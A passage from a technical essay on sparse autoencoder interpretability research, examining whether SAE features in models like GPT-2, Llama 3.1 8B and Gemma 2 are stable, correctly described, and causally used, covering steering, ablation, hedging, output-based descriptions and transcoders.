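Researchers tested the completeness of smaller SAEs by adding features from larger ones, mostly using GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information and it is now counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut they classed a GPT-2 feature as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below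 0.7 with that of every feature in the smaller SAE.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One fired on "make sure", and no feature in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it above about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error exceeded the larger one's by 0.48 when this feature was inactive and by 0.77 when it was active, so the smaller SAE was evidently missing information, not just representing it more coarsely.

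Leask and colleagues tested whether features break down further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which had 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

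The parts also resembled the features of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. So a larger SAE seems both to add information that smaller ones lack and to combine their features into more specific ones, as in the example of the red square.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining variance may be specific to Einstein, in which case the Einstein feature isn't just a combination of the meta-SAE's features. The meta-SAE is also an SAE with a chosen size and sparsity, so there is no more reason to treat its features as final than the original SAE's. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

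### Five coffee features in one layer

If a broad feature has split into narrower ones, the narrower features should overlap a good deal, but each should also respond to some things that the others ignore. Ronge and colleagues tested the five layer-18 coffee features for this pattern, using ten terms chosen to suit each feature's description. The terms for the description about cafés, for example, included "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar". Each column below gives every feature's total rescaled activation on the ten terms chosen for one feature.

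| Feature | Terms for 7546 | Terms for 9463 | Terms for 15276 | Terms for 17350 | Terms for 28590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18/7546, drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 18/9463, coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| 18/15276, coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 18/17350, cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
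| 18/28590, coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

The highest number in the column is on the diagonal only for 18/9463 and 18/17350. If the descriptions distinguished the features, this would be true of every column. The terms for "cultural significance" activate the general coffee feature almost four times as much as the feature they were meant to match.

The terms appeared without surrounding text, which put context-dependent features like 18/7546 at a disadvantage. But someone choosing a feature to monitor or steer has only the descriptions to rely on, and here those descriptions would often lead them to the wrong feature.

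Features with similar descriptions also behave differently in other layers. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across all 32 layers with coffee in their descriptions. Two features in layer 27 have descriptions that mention coffee's cultural side, and they respond similarly to "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only one of them fires on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 share the description "references to coffee" but behave differently.

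The results on seeds suggest that another training run might have divided the subject differently, which may be another reason the five features are so hard to tell apart. Training a second SAE on layer 18 from a new seed would show which of the five reappear. I expect some would not, based on the evidence from Pythia and Llama.

### Too few features, or too few at once

Two of the settings can make features wrong as well as different. The first is a dictionary that is too small. Take the earlier example of mathematics and algebra, and suppose that 30% of tokens have the general mathematics activation $\mathbf{p}$ and 10% have the algebra activation $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. If the SAE has room for only one feature, the natural choice is $\mathbf{p}$. But if the feature's direction tilts from $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\mathbf{c}$ by an angle $\theta$, the average squared error is

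$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error is 0.10 at $\theta = 0$ and falls to 0.07 at about 17 degrees. The mathematics feature therefore includes a small algebra component, because a direction that is slightly wrong for everything gives a lower error than one that fits mathematics exactly and ignores algebra.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this effect hedging and show that ordinary correlation can cause it too. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, they added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued the training, and measured how much further the old features moved along the new features' directions than along random ones. This movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536.

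Making an SAE larger increases absorption but reduces hedging. Chanin and colleagues find the same tradeoff in Matryoshka SAEs, whose small inner dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its L0, the average number of features it uses per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture of true features that tend to occur together. This SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the true features and the same L0 had 4.88, so training favours the mixtures. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but left many features intact.

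Nobody knows the right L0 for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between decoder directions, which should rise when features mix. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near there. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The Llama Scope SAE that Delisle and Tan measured had an L0 of 32, though the right value could be different for the larger model it was trained on.

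The estimate assumes that a model's true features are nearly perpendicular, and the researchers trust it more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. In the work on seeds, raising $K$ made SAEs agree less, whereas one might expect more agreement if higher values brought SAEs closer to the true features. The two studies used different models and different parts of the network, so this mismatch doesn't refute either, but raising L0 may not make features more reproducible.

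### Could different features carry the same information?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that two sets of features may differ one by one and still describe the same thing. Take four perpendicular directions $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}$. The four combinations

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{d}),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{d}),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{d}),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{d})$$

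cover exactly the same space, but none has a similarity above 0.5 with any of the originals. A test with a cutoff of 0.7 would find nothing in common.

There is some evidence that the directions an SAE learns depend on the random seed, while the space they span is a stable property of the activations. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that the spaces covered by SAE features are similar even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds.

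The second finding is more informative. An SAE with tens of thousands of features in a space of a few thousand dimensions can cover the whole space almost whatever it learns, so a shared space means little unless that space is small. The second finding also makes the instability less worrying, because the features that matter most for prediction would be the ones that recur.

But a shared subspace doesn't justify the descriptions of individual features. Sparsity normally favours one set of axes, since rebuilding $\mathbf{a}$ alone takes one feature in the first set and four in the second. If different runs produce different axes, then probably no set is much sparser than the others, and there's little reason to give each axis its own name. The stable unit would be the subspace, which feature pages don't describe.

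Another reply is that a larger SAE is like a stronger microscope. This comparison fits the San Francisco features, but it fits the Einstein example less well, because there the larger SAE combined things that the smaller ones kept separate.

Some newer methods aim to make features more stable. According to Paulo and Belrose, Marks and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds while pushing them to agree, which produced better SAEs. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed Archetypal SAEs for vision models, with stable features as an explicit goal. Such methods could make feature lists more dependable, but agreement between SAEs is weaker evidence when the training rewards it.

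### Would a stable feature be part of the computation?

If a feature reappeared with every seed, dictionary size and text sample, that would rule out an accident of training, but the feature might still reflect only a regular pattern in the text. Heimersheim's imagined feature for Wikipedia citations could reappear in every run, whether or not the model uses it. So could single-word features like those that SAEs found in networks with random weights.

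Some mistakes should also be stable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two true features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. Every run could then merge them in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the true features even if it starts from them. Two SAEs with the same low L0 might therefore learn the same mixtures of features.

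A model could use a feature even if it appears in only some SAEs. For example, the feature might represent a rare concept that only one SAE in nine has room for, such as the country names in Supreme Court citations. Repeating the training is still a useful check before relying on a particular feature. It takes little compute, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend it for any claim about individual features. But testing whether the model uses the feature requires changing it and observing the output.

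## Does changing a feature change the model's output as its description predicts?

There are two common ways to change a feature. Ablation takes the feature's contribution out of the layer's activation. Steering pushes the activation along the feature's decoder direction, usually on every token while the model writes. For a feature with activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, the two operations are

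$$\text{ablation: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{w}_i \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, which can be positive or negative. The model's later layers then run as usual on $\mathbf{x}'$.

If researchers change a feature's activation and keep the text fixed, any difference in the output must come from that change. Sample text alone can't show this effect, because when a coffee feature fires and the model goes on to write about coffee, the earlier text may have caused both. Ronge and colleagues repeat an example from Templeton and colleagues, who asked Claude how to get to a grocery store down the street. Claude normally answered "Walk." When Templeton's team set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation, Claude answered "Walk across the bridge".

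### Steering Llama with single features

Ronge and colleagues steered features of Llama 3.1 8B and generated 70 tokens each time. Several features did what their descriptions suggest. Llama normally continues "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, but with the coffee feature 18/9463 at a coefficient of 2, it wrote about coffee. With the coefficient at −2, a prompt that had led to "100% Arabica coffee" led to "100% natural" instead. The feature for regret and mourning, at a coefficient of 10, changed the continuation of "The best thing that ever happened to me was" from a love letter to a story about going blind. The feature for lists, at 15, changed an explanation of photosynthesis to a lettered list of pigments.

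Other features had effects that fit their firing patterns better than their descriptions. At −10, the "exposure to hazards" feature removed the word "exposure" from a text about camera settings. The Morocco feature changed "Algeria" to "Morocco" at 10, but at 15 it also filled a text about someone's daily routine with the word "morning".

The best example is feature 29/30028, which is described as "references to coffee" but fires on "coff". Llama normally completes a sentence about five people at a funeral with "coffin", but with the feature at −20 it wrote "casket". The word changed but kept its meaning, as we would expect if the feature concerns letters.

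On a different prompt, the same feature at a coefficient of 10 makes Llama name coffee as its favourite drink, although it didn't fire on the coffee terms in the barista passage. Anyone who tested only the drink prompt would have concluded that the description was right.

Some results fit neither the feature's description nor any obvious alternative. When Llama was asked for its favourite sport, the tennis feature changed its answer from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5, hot tea at 6, and badly broken text at 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed Llama's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and larger coefficients didn't produce a pigeon.

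Ronge and colleagues take such results as evidence that steering is fragile, but they print only one output for each setting. Llama's output is partly random at each token, and small changes can lead to a different text. Even the unsteered text for "My favorite drink is" differs between two of their tables, despite a fixed random seed. With a breakfast prompt, steering one coffee feature at a setting of −1 removed the mention of coffee, but the output at −2 mentioned it again.

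The tennis result may therefore be less strange than it looks. Suppose that Llama would normally name tennis 5% of the time, and that each unit of steering multiplies the odds of tennis by some constant factor. If the first unit raises those odds by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.0526 \times 2.72}{1 + 0.0526 \times 2.72} \approx 12.5\%$$

At that point the feature has more than doubled the chance of "tennis", but Llama will still usually name another sport. If a larger coefficient raises the odds by a factor of 20, Llama will answer "tennis" about half the time. When we see only one sample at each coefficient, a smooth rise in the probability of "tennis" can look as if the feature pushes Llama toward soccer first and tennis later. Measuring that probability directly would show which is happening.

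### What did the coefficient multiply?

Ronge and colleagues describe their steering rule in two ways that don't agree. In the main text, they say that they took the feature's current value and added that value times the coefficient, which amounts to

$$f_i' = (1 + c)\,f_i$$

Because this rule multiplies the feature's activation, it has no effect where the feature is inactive, whatever the coefficient is. "My favorite drink is" contains no coffee term, so the coffee feature is probably inactive on those words. But the feature does fire on the begin-of-text token, about as strongly as on words related to coffee. The rule could have had an effect there, and attention would carry that effect to later tokens. In that case, the experiment would have tested a side effect of the first token and would be little evidence of how the feature behaves on text about coffee.

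According to the appendix, however, the coefficients multiply the feature vectors. This is the additive rule, which also works on inactive features. An example in Neuronpedia's documentation uses additive steering with the same seed and temperature as the study. The funeral result also suggests additive steering, because "coff" doesn't appear in the prompt and the feature would probably have been inactive just before "coffin".

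Additive steering is therefore the more likely rule, though this evidence doesn't prove it. If steering is additive, the money feature's peak of 156.0 on the begin-of-text token didn't magnify its steering, and the erratic results with that feature need another explanation.

The additive rule also affects how to read the comparison of the three "references to coffee" features. This table summarises how Llama continued the drink prompt with each of them:

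| Coefficient | 6/25623 | 19/12587 | 29/30028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | margaritas, then coffee | margaritas | margaritas |
| 5 | "coffee" over and over | coffee | margaritas |
| 10 | jumbled coffee words | coffee | coffee |
| 30 | fragments | jumbled coffee words | coffee |
| 50 | fragments | jumbled coffee words | breaks down after "coffee" |

Ronge and colleagues see a serious problem for interpretability in features that share a description but behave differently. Some of the difference may only be a matter of scale, though. What matters to the later layers is the size of the push relative to the activation,

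$$\frac{\alpha\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\|}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

and the vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer. The researchers themselves noticed that feature activations grow in deeper layers. A coefficient of 5 could therefore be a violent push in layer 6 and a slight one in layer 29. All three features do make Llama write about coffee at some strength. But scale can't explain why they fire on different words.

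Steering can also reveal something a description misses. Feature 18/28590 has the description "references to coffee and its cultural significance". At strength 5, it made Llama write about coffee and then at length about green and white tea. At 20 and 30, the output broke down into tea-trade terms such as "orthodox", "estate", "leaf grade" and "auction". The feature may have more to do with how people grow and grade such products than with coffee culture. Very strong steering produces strange text, so this is only a possibility to test.

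### Descriptions based on the output

Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay less attention to what a feature responds to and more to what changing it does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried to write descriptions on that basis. They used two methods. The cheaper one doesn't need any text. It passes the feature's direction straight to the end of the model, skipping the layers in between:

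$$\mathbf{s} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{w}_i)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method raises the feature's activation while the model being studied processes 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

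They compared these descriptions with ordinary ones based on excerpts. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with two random features, adjusting the strength so that all three changed the model's predictions equally. A judge model then read the description and tried to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched it.

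On residual-stream SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, excerpt-based descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time. The two output-based methods passed 56.5% and 55% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, so all three are worse than they may seem. If the judge either recognises the right texts or guesses, and recognises a share $k$ of them, then

$$\text{pass rate} = k + \frac{1-k}{3}$$

A rate of 49% corresponds to a $k$ of about 24%, and 56.5% to about 35%. So for most features, the judge could not recognise the effect of steering from either kind of description. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, and the texts were at most 25 tokens long, so a stronger judge with longer texts might have done better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call this test fairly noisy.

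The output-based methods had an advantage in this test because it amplifies the feature and examines the resulting text, which is close to how the second method collects its tokens. The result is therefore less surprising, though the descriptions are still just as useful for steering.

On the input test, excerpt-based descriptions did better than output-based ones but passed only about 57% of the time. That is low for a test that a description can pass when only one of five sentences makes the feature fire. The result fits the earlier finding that sentences written from a description often fail to make the feature fire. Giving the describing model both excerpts and output tokens raised the rate to 67%, so information about a feature's effect on the output also seems to help predict when the feature fires.

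### How often do the two kinds of description agree?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared excerpt-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output-based one is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

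In one example, a feature fires on text about competition in business and promotes words about war. Together, these descriptions of its input and its effect on the output suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Either description alone would be accurate but would give a poor idea of the feature.

The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because the comparison left out the many descriptions that failed at least one of the two tests, and those are less likely to agree.

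They also used output tokens to search for inputs that activate supposedly dead features. Of 1,850 SAE features that had never fired on the text used to describe them, they activated 62% of those from the residual stream and 9% of those from the feed-forward blocks. In most cases, a begin-of-text token followed by one other token was enough. Some of this success may come from trying about 1,600 prompts per feature, but the result confirms that a feature can look dead just because the sample text contains no input that activates it.

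According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found that several scores for how well a description predicts a feature's firing correlate negatively with a score for how well it predicts the effect of intervening on the feature. This could happen even if no description is wrong. For example, an alphabet feature has a simple effect on the next token but fires on text with no common subject. Later layers may use a feature that detects a single word in many ways, even though its inputs are simple.

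Templeton and colleagues found a related gap in Claude. Ronge and colleagues report that how strongly a feature fires was a much poorer guide to the effect of ablating it than an estimate called attribution. A common form of attribution multiplies the feature's activation by the slope of the output along its direction:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, y\right)$$

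where $y$ is the score of the token in question. A feature can fire strongly and still have an attribution near zero if small movements along its direction don't affect $y$. Someone who lists the strongest features on a passage may therefore miss the ones that matter most to what the model writes next.

### Does a feature have the same effect everywhere?

Removing a feature always moves the layer's activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Hoang and Chatterjee measured this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with their Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each.

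They first checked whether certain features affect Gemma's performance on four tasks: copying a word that followed an earlier pattern, giving the label attached to certain trigger words, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating a word. For each task, they selected features that fired on at least 90% of the examples and removed them together at the last token of the prompt. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar firing rates and strengths. They used only examples that Gemma had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table gives the accuracy after removal, with the control in brackets.

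| Task | Standard SAE | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Trigger words | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Made-up rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing nine TopK features ruined Gemma's performance on the trigger-word task, while removing nine similar features did little. This is some of the best evidence that SAE features can carry information the model uses. Because the nine were removed together, the result doesn't show that any one of them is necessary.

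The researchers then removed one feature at a time in many contexts, and recorded the change in the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. If $\Delta_a$ is the change in context $a$, then the average agreement over $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature nearly always shifts the scores in the same direction. The researchers also looked for more complex patterns, such as effects that stay within a few directions.

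They applied this to the 239 features selected for the four tasks, counting a feature once for each task and SAE. Only three had effects in a single consistent direction, and three more had effects in a few directions. Another 74 had effects too scattered to summarize simply, and the remaining 159 fit none of the categories. Features that help change which country Gemma assigns to a city had somewhat more orderly effects. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had effects with some simple structure. But only 25 out of 10,632 had effects in a single consistent direction, a smaller share than for the four tasks.

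Hoang and Chatterjee conclude that a feature can be interpretable and important to the output without giving a stable direction for steering. For the task features, the tasks themselves make this result almost unavoidable. Suppose a feature helps with copying, and removing it lowers only the score of the word that Gemma should copy. The effects in two contexts then have a cosine of 1 if the word is the same and 0 if it differs. With 50 equally common words, $C$ would be about 0.02, even though the feature does the same job every time. A low $C$ is therefore evidence against descriptions such as "promotes the word 'apple'", but not against the feature being part of the computation.

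The country features are harder to interpret. The selection procedure was supposed to find a small set of features that control a city's country, but for the standard SAE it picked 12,900, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. The categories also have cutoffs, so a feature whose effects agree fairly well can still count as having no consistent direction. Finally, the study only removed features, so its results don't show whether pushing them strongly would have a more or less uniform effect.

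### Simpler ways to find a direction

A common way to find a steering direction without an SAE is to take the difference between the average activations on text with the desired property and on text without it, as with Qwen's refusal direction. According to Hoang and Chatterjee, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE features steer unreliably and often do worse than simpler methods. The earlier comparison on 113 classification tasks had similar results for detecting concepts.

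There is a fairly simple reason why subtraction could work better. Every activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $\mathbf{e}$. Averaging over the two sets and subtracting gives

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_- = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}\right)\mathbf{w}_i + \left(\bar{\mathbf{e}}_+ - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_-\right)$$

The difference therefore combines every feature that is more active in one set than the other, along with anything relevant that the SAE missed. If an SAE has split the concept of coffee among five features, steering with one of them uses only part of this sum. But the sum also includes any unintended differences between the two sets, such as style or length.

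The comparison is also a little unfair to SAEs, because subtraction works only for concepts that someone has already named. Poor steering may partly reflect a poor choice of features, too. According to Hoang and Chatterjee, Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that some features mainly capture patterns in the input, while others have an effect on the output that people can understand. Choosing features by the text that activates them can miss the second group. Describing features by their effect on the output could improve the choice.

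Anthropic's own tests had mixed results. Ronge and colleagues report that Durmus and colleagues steered Claude with 29 features in 2024, and that steering coefficients between −5 and 5 did little damage to its performance on a broad test of knowledge. Steering with a feature for neutrality and impartiality also lowered a measure of social bias, but features with labels about discrimination did not change the output predictably. Ronge and colleagues object that the model could have kept its performance because the features have little effect at all. That is a fair objection to the performance result, but not to the drop in measured bias.

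### From an effect to the model's computation

Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Suppose that the later layers read only a direction $\mathbf{r}$, and that an SAE feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it. Steering with the feature moves the activation along $\mathbf{r}$ by

$$\alpha\,\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{r} = 0.2\,\alpha$$

A coefficient five times as large therefore has the same effect through $\mathbf{r}$ as steering with $\mathbf{r}$ itself. The text would change in the expected way, even though the model uses a rather different direction from the one used for steering. Most of the added vector lies in other directions, where it might do nothing or might break the text. This could be one reason SAEs with mostly random decoder directions do so well on RAVEL.

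Adding a large multiple of a feature's direction can also produce activations that never occur on ordinary text. Llama may write about coffee when someone adds ten units of a coffee direction at every token, including "the" and "is", but we can't infer from this what the feature does in a normal sentence. Ablation is less prone to this problem because it removes only the activation the feature already has.

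Ablation can err the other way when features are redundant, as the airplane units may have been. Take a neuron whose output is

$$g = \min(1,\; f_1 + f_2)$$

with both features at 1. Removing either one leaves $g$ at 1, and removing both takes it to 0. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that the neuron uses neither.

The Gemma ablations suggest that this is a practical problem. On the made-up rules, removing 78 features of the standard SAE left Gemma with 71.3% accuracy, while removing 20 Matryoshka features left it with 17.9%. Gemma and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the SAEs divide up the activations and which features were selected. The size of an ablation's effect therefore depends partly on the SAE. The standard SAE may have spread the same information over more features, or left more of it in the reconstruction error,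 which the researchers put back after each removal.

A more convincing test would keep the feature within its normal range and compare its effect with that of other directions. For 18/9463, one could take a sentence in which the feature is inactive, raise it to the level it reaches on "espresso", and measure how much the probability of coffee words rises compared with that of tea words. Making changes of the same size along random directions, and along other features that fire about as often, would show how much of the effect is specific to this feature. Repeating the test in many contexts would give an average and a spread, rather than the single outputs in the Llama study.

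Even a feature that passed this test might, like "red square" in the earlier example, combine things that the model computes separately.

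## Can features be derived from what the model computes?

An ordinary SAE is trained on only one layer's activations, so its features can combine things that later layers use separately. The easiest remedy is to keep the features and compare them with the model's weights, which determine what later layers can read.

### Reading a feature through the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do this for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature they calculate two scores for every token in the vocabulary. The output score shows which tokens the feature promotes, and comes from the same calculation that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used for their descriptions. The input score is

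$$\mathbf{s}^{in}_i = W_E\,\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i$$

where $W_E$ holds the vectors with which tokens enter the model. A high input score means that the token tends to activate the feature. Liu and Deng also put decoder directions through the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. This shows whether a feature changes what its token attends to, or how much attention the token receives.

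They call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Based on output scores, an average of 24.0% of features per layer meet these criteria in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama.

These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion by construction. The share passing all three would be 12.5% if the criteria were independent and 50% if they always agreed. In Gemma 2 2B, the share ranges from 9.9% with stricter cutoffs to 50.4% with looser ones. So the method doesn't give a meaningful count of the features it can explain.

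The differences between layers are more stable. In Llama, almost no features in early layers promote a coherent set of output tokens, while more than half of those in the last layer do. Early features more often respond to a coherent set of input tokens. A description based only on output would therefore miss many early features.

Liu and Deng checked the output scores by removing features from the running model. In 16 layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1. Removing another feature that was active on the same token changed that score by only 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they tested each semantic feature where it fired most strongly. They matched the other feature on the length of its decoder direction but not on its activation, so it may have been firing weakly.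 Still, the weights predicted which token's score would change.

The attention results need another control, using random directions. In Gemma 2, the number of features with a specialised attention role rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between local and full attention. Llama, which doesn't alternate, shows no such pattern. Liu and Deng conclude that the features reflect the model's architecture. But their measure multiplies each feature by the next layer's attention weights, so random directions might show the same pattern.

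Weights can also reveal what makes a feature fire. In an earlier set of case studies, researchers traced five features of one- and two-layer transformers back to the input. Where a feed-forward block lay in between, they took the slope of the feature's activation with respect to the block's input on a particular token,

$$\mathbf{v} = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, f_i\big(m(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

where $m$ is the function that the block computes. They then compared $\mathbf{v}$ with each token's starting vector. One feature's top excerpts suggested that it fires only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, which is common in code. The calculation led them to a Hindi character that also activates it.

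A slope describes the block only near one input, so it can mislead. For a feature that fires on the "'t" in words like "don't", the slopes suggested that attention was irrelevant, but intervening on attention suggested that it mattered.

These methods leave the SAE's features unchanged. In the example of the four coloured objects, they would start from "red square" and "red circle" and could at most show that the next layer processes the two similarly. The methods need little or no text themselves, but the SAE still learned its features from a text sample.

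### Changing what the autoencoder has to reproduce

A more thorough remedy is to change the SAE's training. Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs in 2024. During training, the reconstruction goes back into the model, and the loss compares the next-token probabilities $\hat{p}$ that result with the original probabilities $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e} = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})| + \beta \sum_{k} \|\mathbf{x}^{k} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{k}\|_2^2$$

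The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. It replaces the reconstruction error in the ordinary loss. The optional last term compares the activations in later layers $k$. Without it, an SAE could produce the right output through later activations quite unlike the model's own.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses the same divergence as a test. It replaces a layer's activation with an SAE's reconstruction and averages the effect over layers. When the divergence is part of the training loss, it influences every feature.

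Braun and colleagues reported that their SAEs preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active features. End-to-end training also doesn't reward an SAE for representing structure that the model doesn't use, such as the curve in the network that adds two numbers. But it wouldn't make the SAE separate colour from shape. The four combined features reconstruct every object exactly, so their divergence is also zero, and they still have the lower sparsity penalty.

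Transcoders change the target in a different way. An SAE encodes and reconstructs activations at the same place, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, whereas a transcoder takes a feed-forward block's input and predicts its output. If the block computes $m(\mathbf{x})$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \Big\|\,m(\mathbf{x}) - \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i - \mathbf{b}^{dec}\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

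The features now have to do the block's work, and that makes it easier to trace a connection from one layer to another. Leaving aside normalisation, feature $i$ in an earlier transcoder contributes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) \times \left(\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}^{enc}_j\right)$$

to the number that decides whether feature $j$ in a later one fires. The first factor depends on the text, while the second depends only on the transcoders' weights and is the same for every input. With ordinary SAEs, researchers would have to approximate the block between the two features, as in the case studies above.

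*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. So making tracing easier didn't seem to make the features much worse.

Whether a transcoder would separate colour from shape depends on what the block computes. If the block reads only colour, a red square and a red circle produce the same output, and one "red" feature can handle both. If the block reads both properties and writes a separate result for each, combined features such as "red square" again reproduce its output with a lower penalty than separate features. A transcoder therefore leaves out properties the block doesn't use, but it can still merge properties the block processes separately.

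### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can also match a block's output while computing it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this a problem of mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to how different sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order by different steps.

A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose that a block takes three numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each:

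$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

In most of the training data, only one of the three numbers is non-zero, and it lies between −1 and 1. But the input (1, 1, 1) also occurs very often, perhaps because the sample contains many copies of one passage.

Now take a TopK transcoder with $K = 1$. If it copies the block's six neurons as six features, it handles all the ordinary inputs perfectly. On (1, 1, 1), however, only one feature can be active, so it gets just one of the three outputs right. A seventh feature solves this:

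$$f_7 = \sqrt{3}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2), \qquad \mathbf{w}^{dec}_7 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(1, 1, 1)$$

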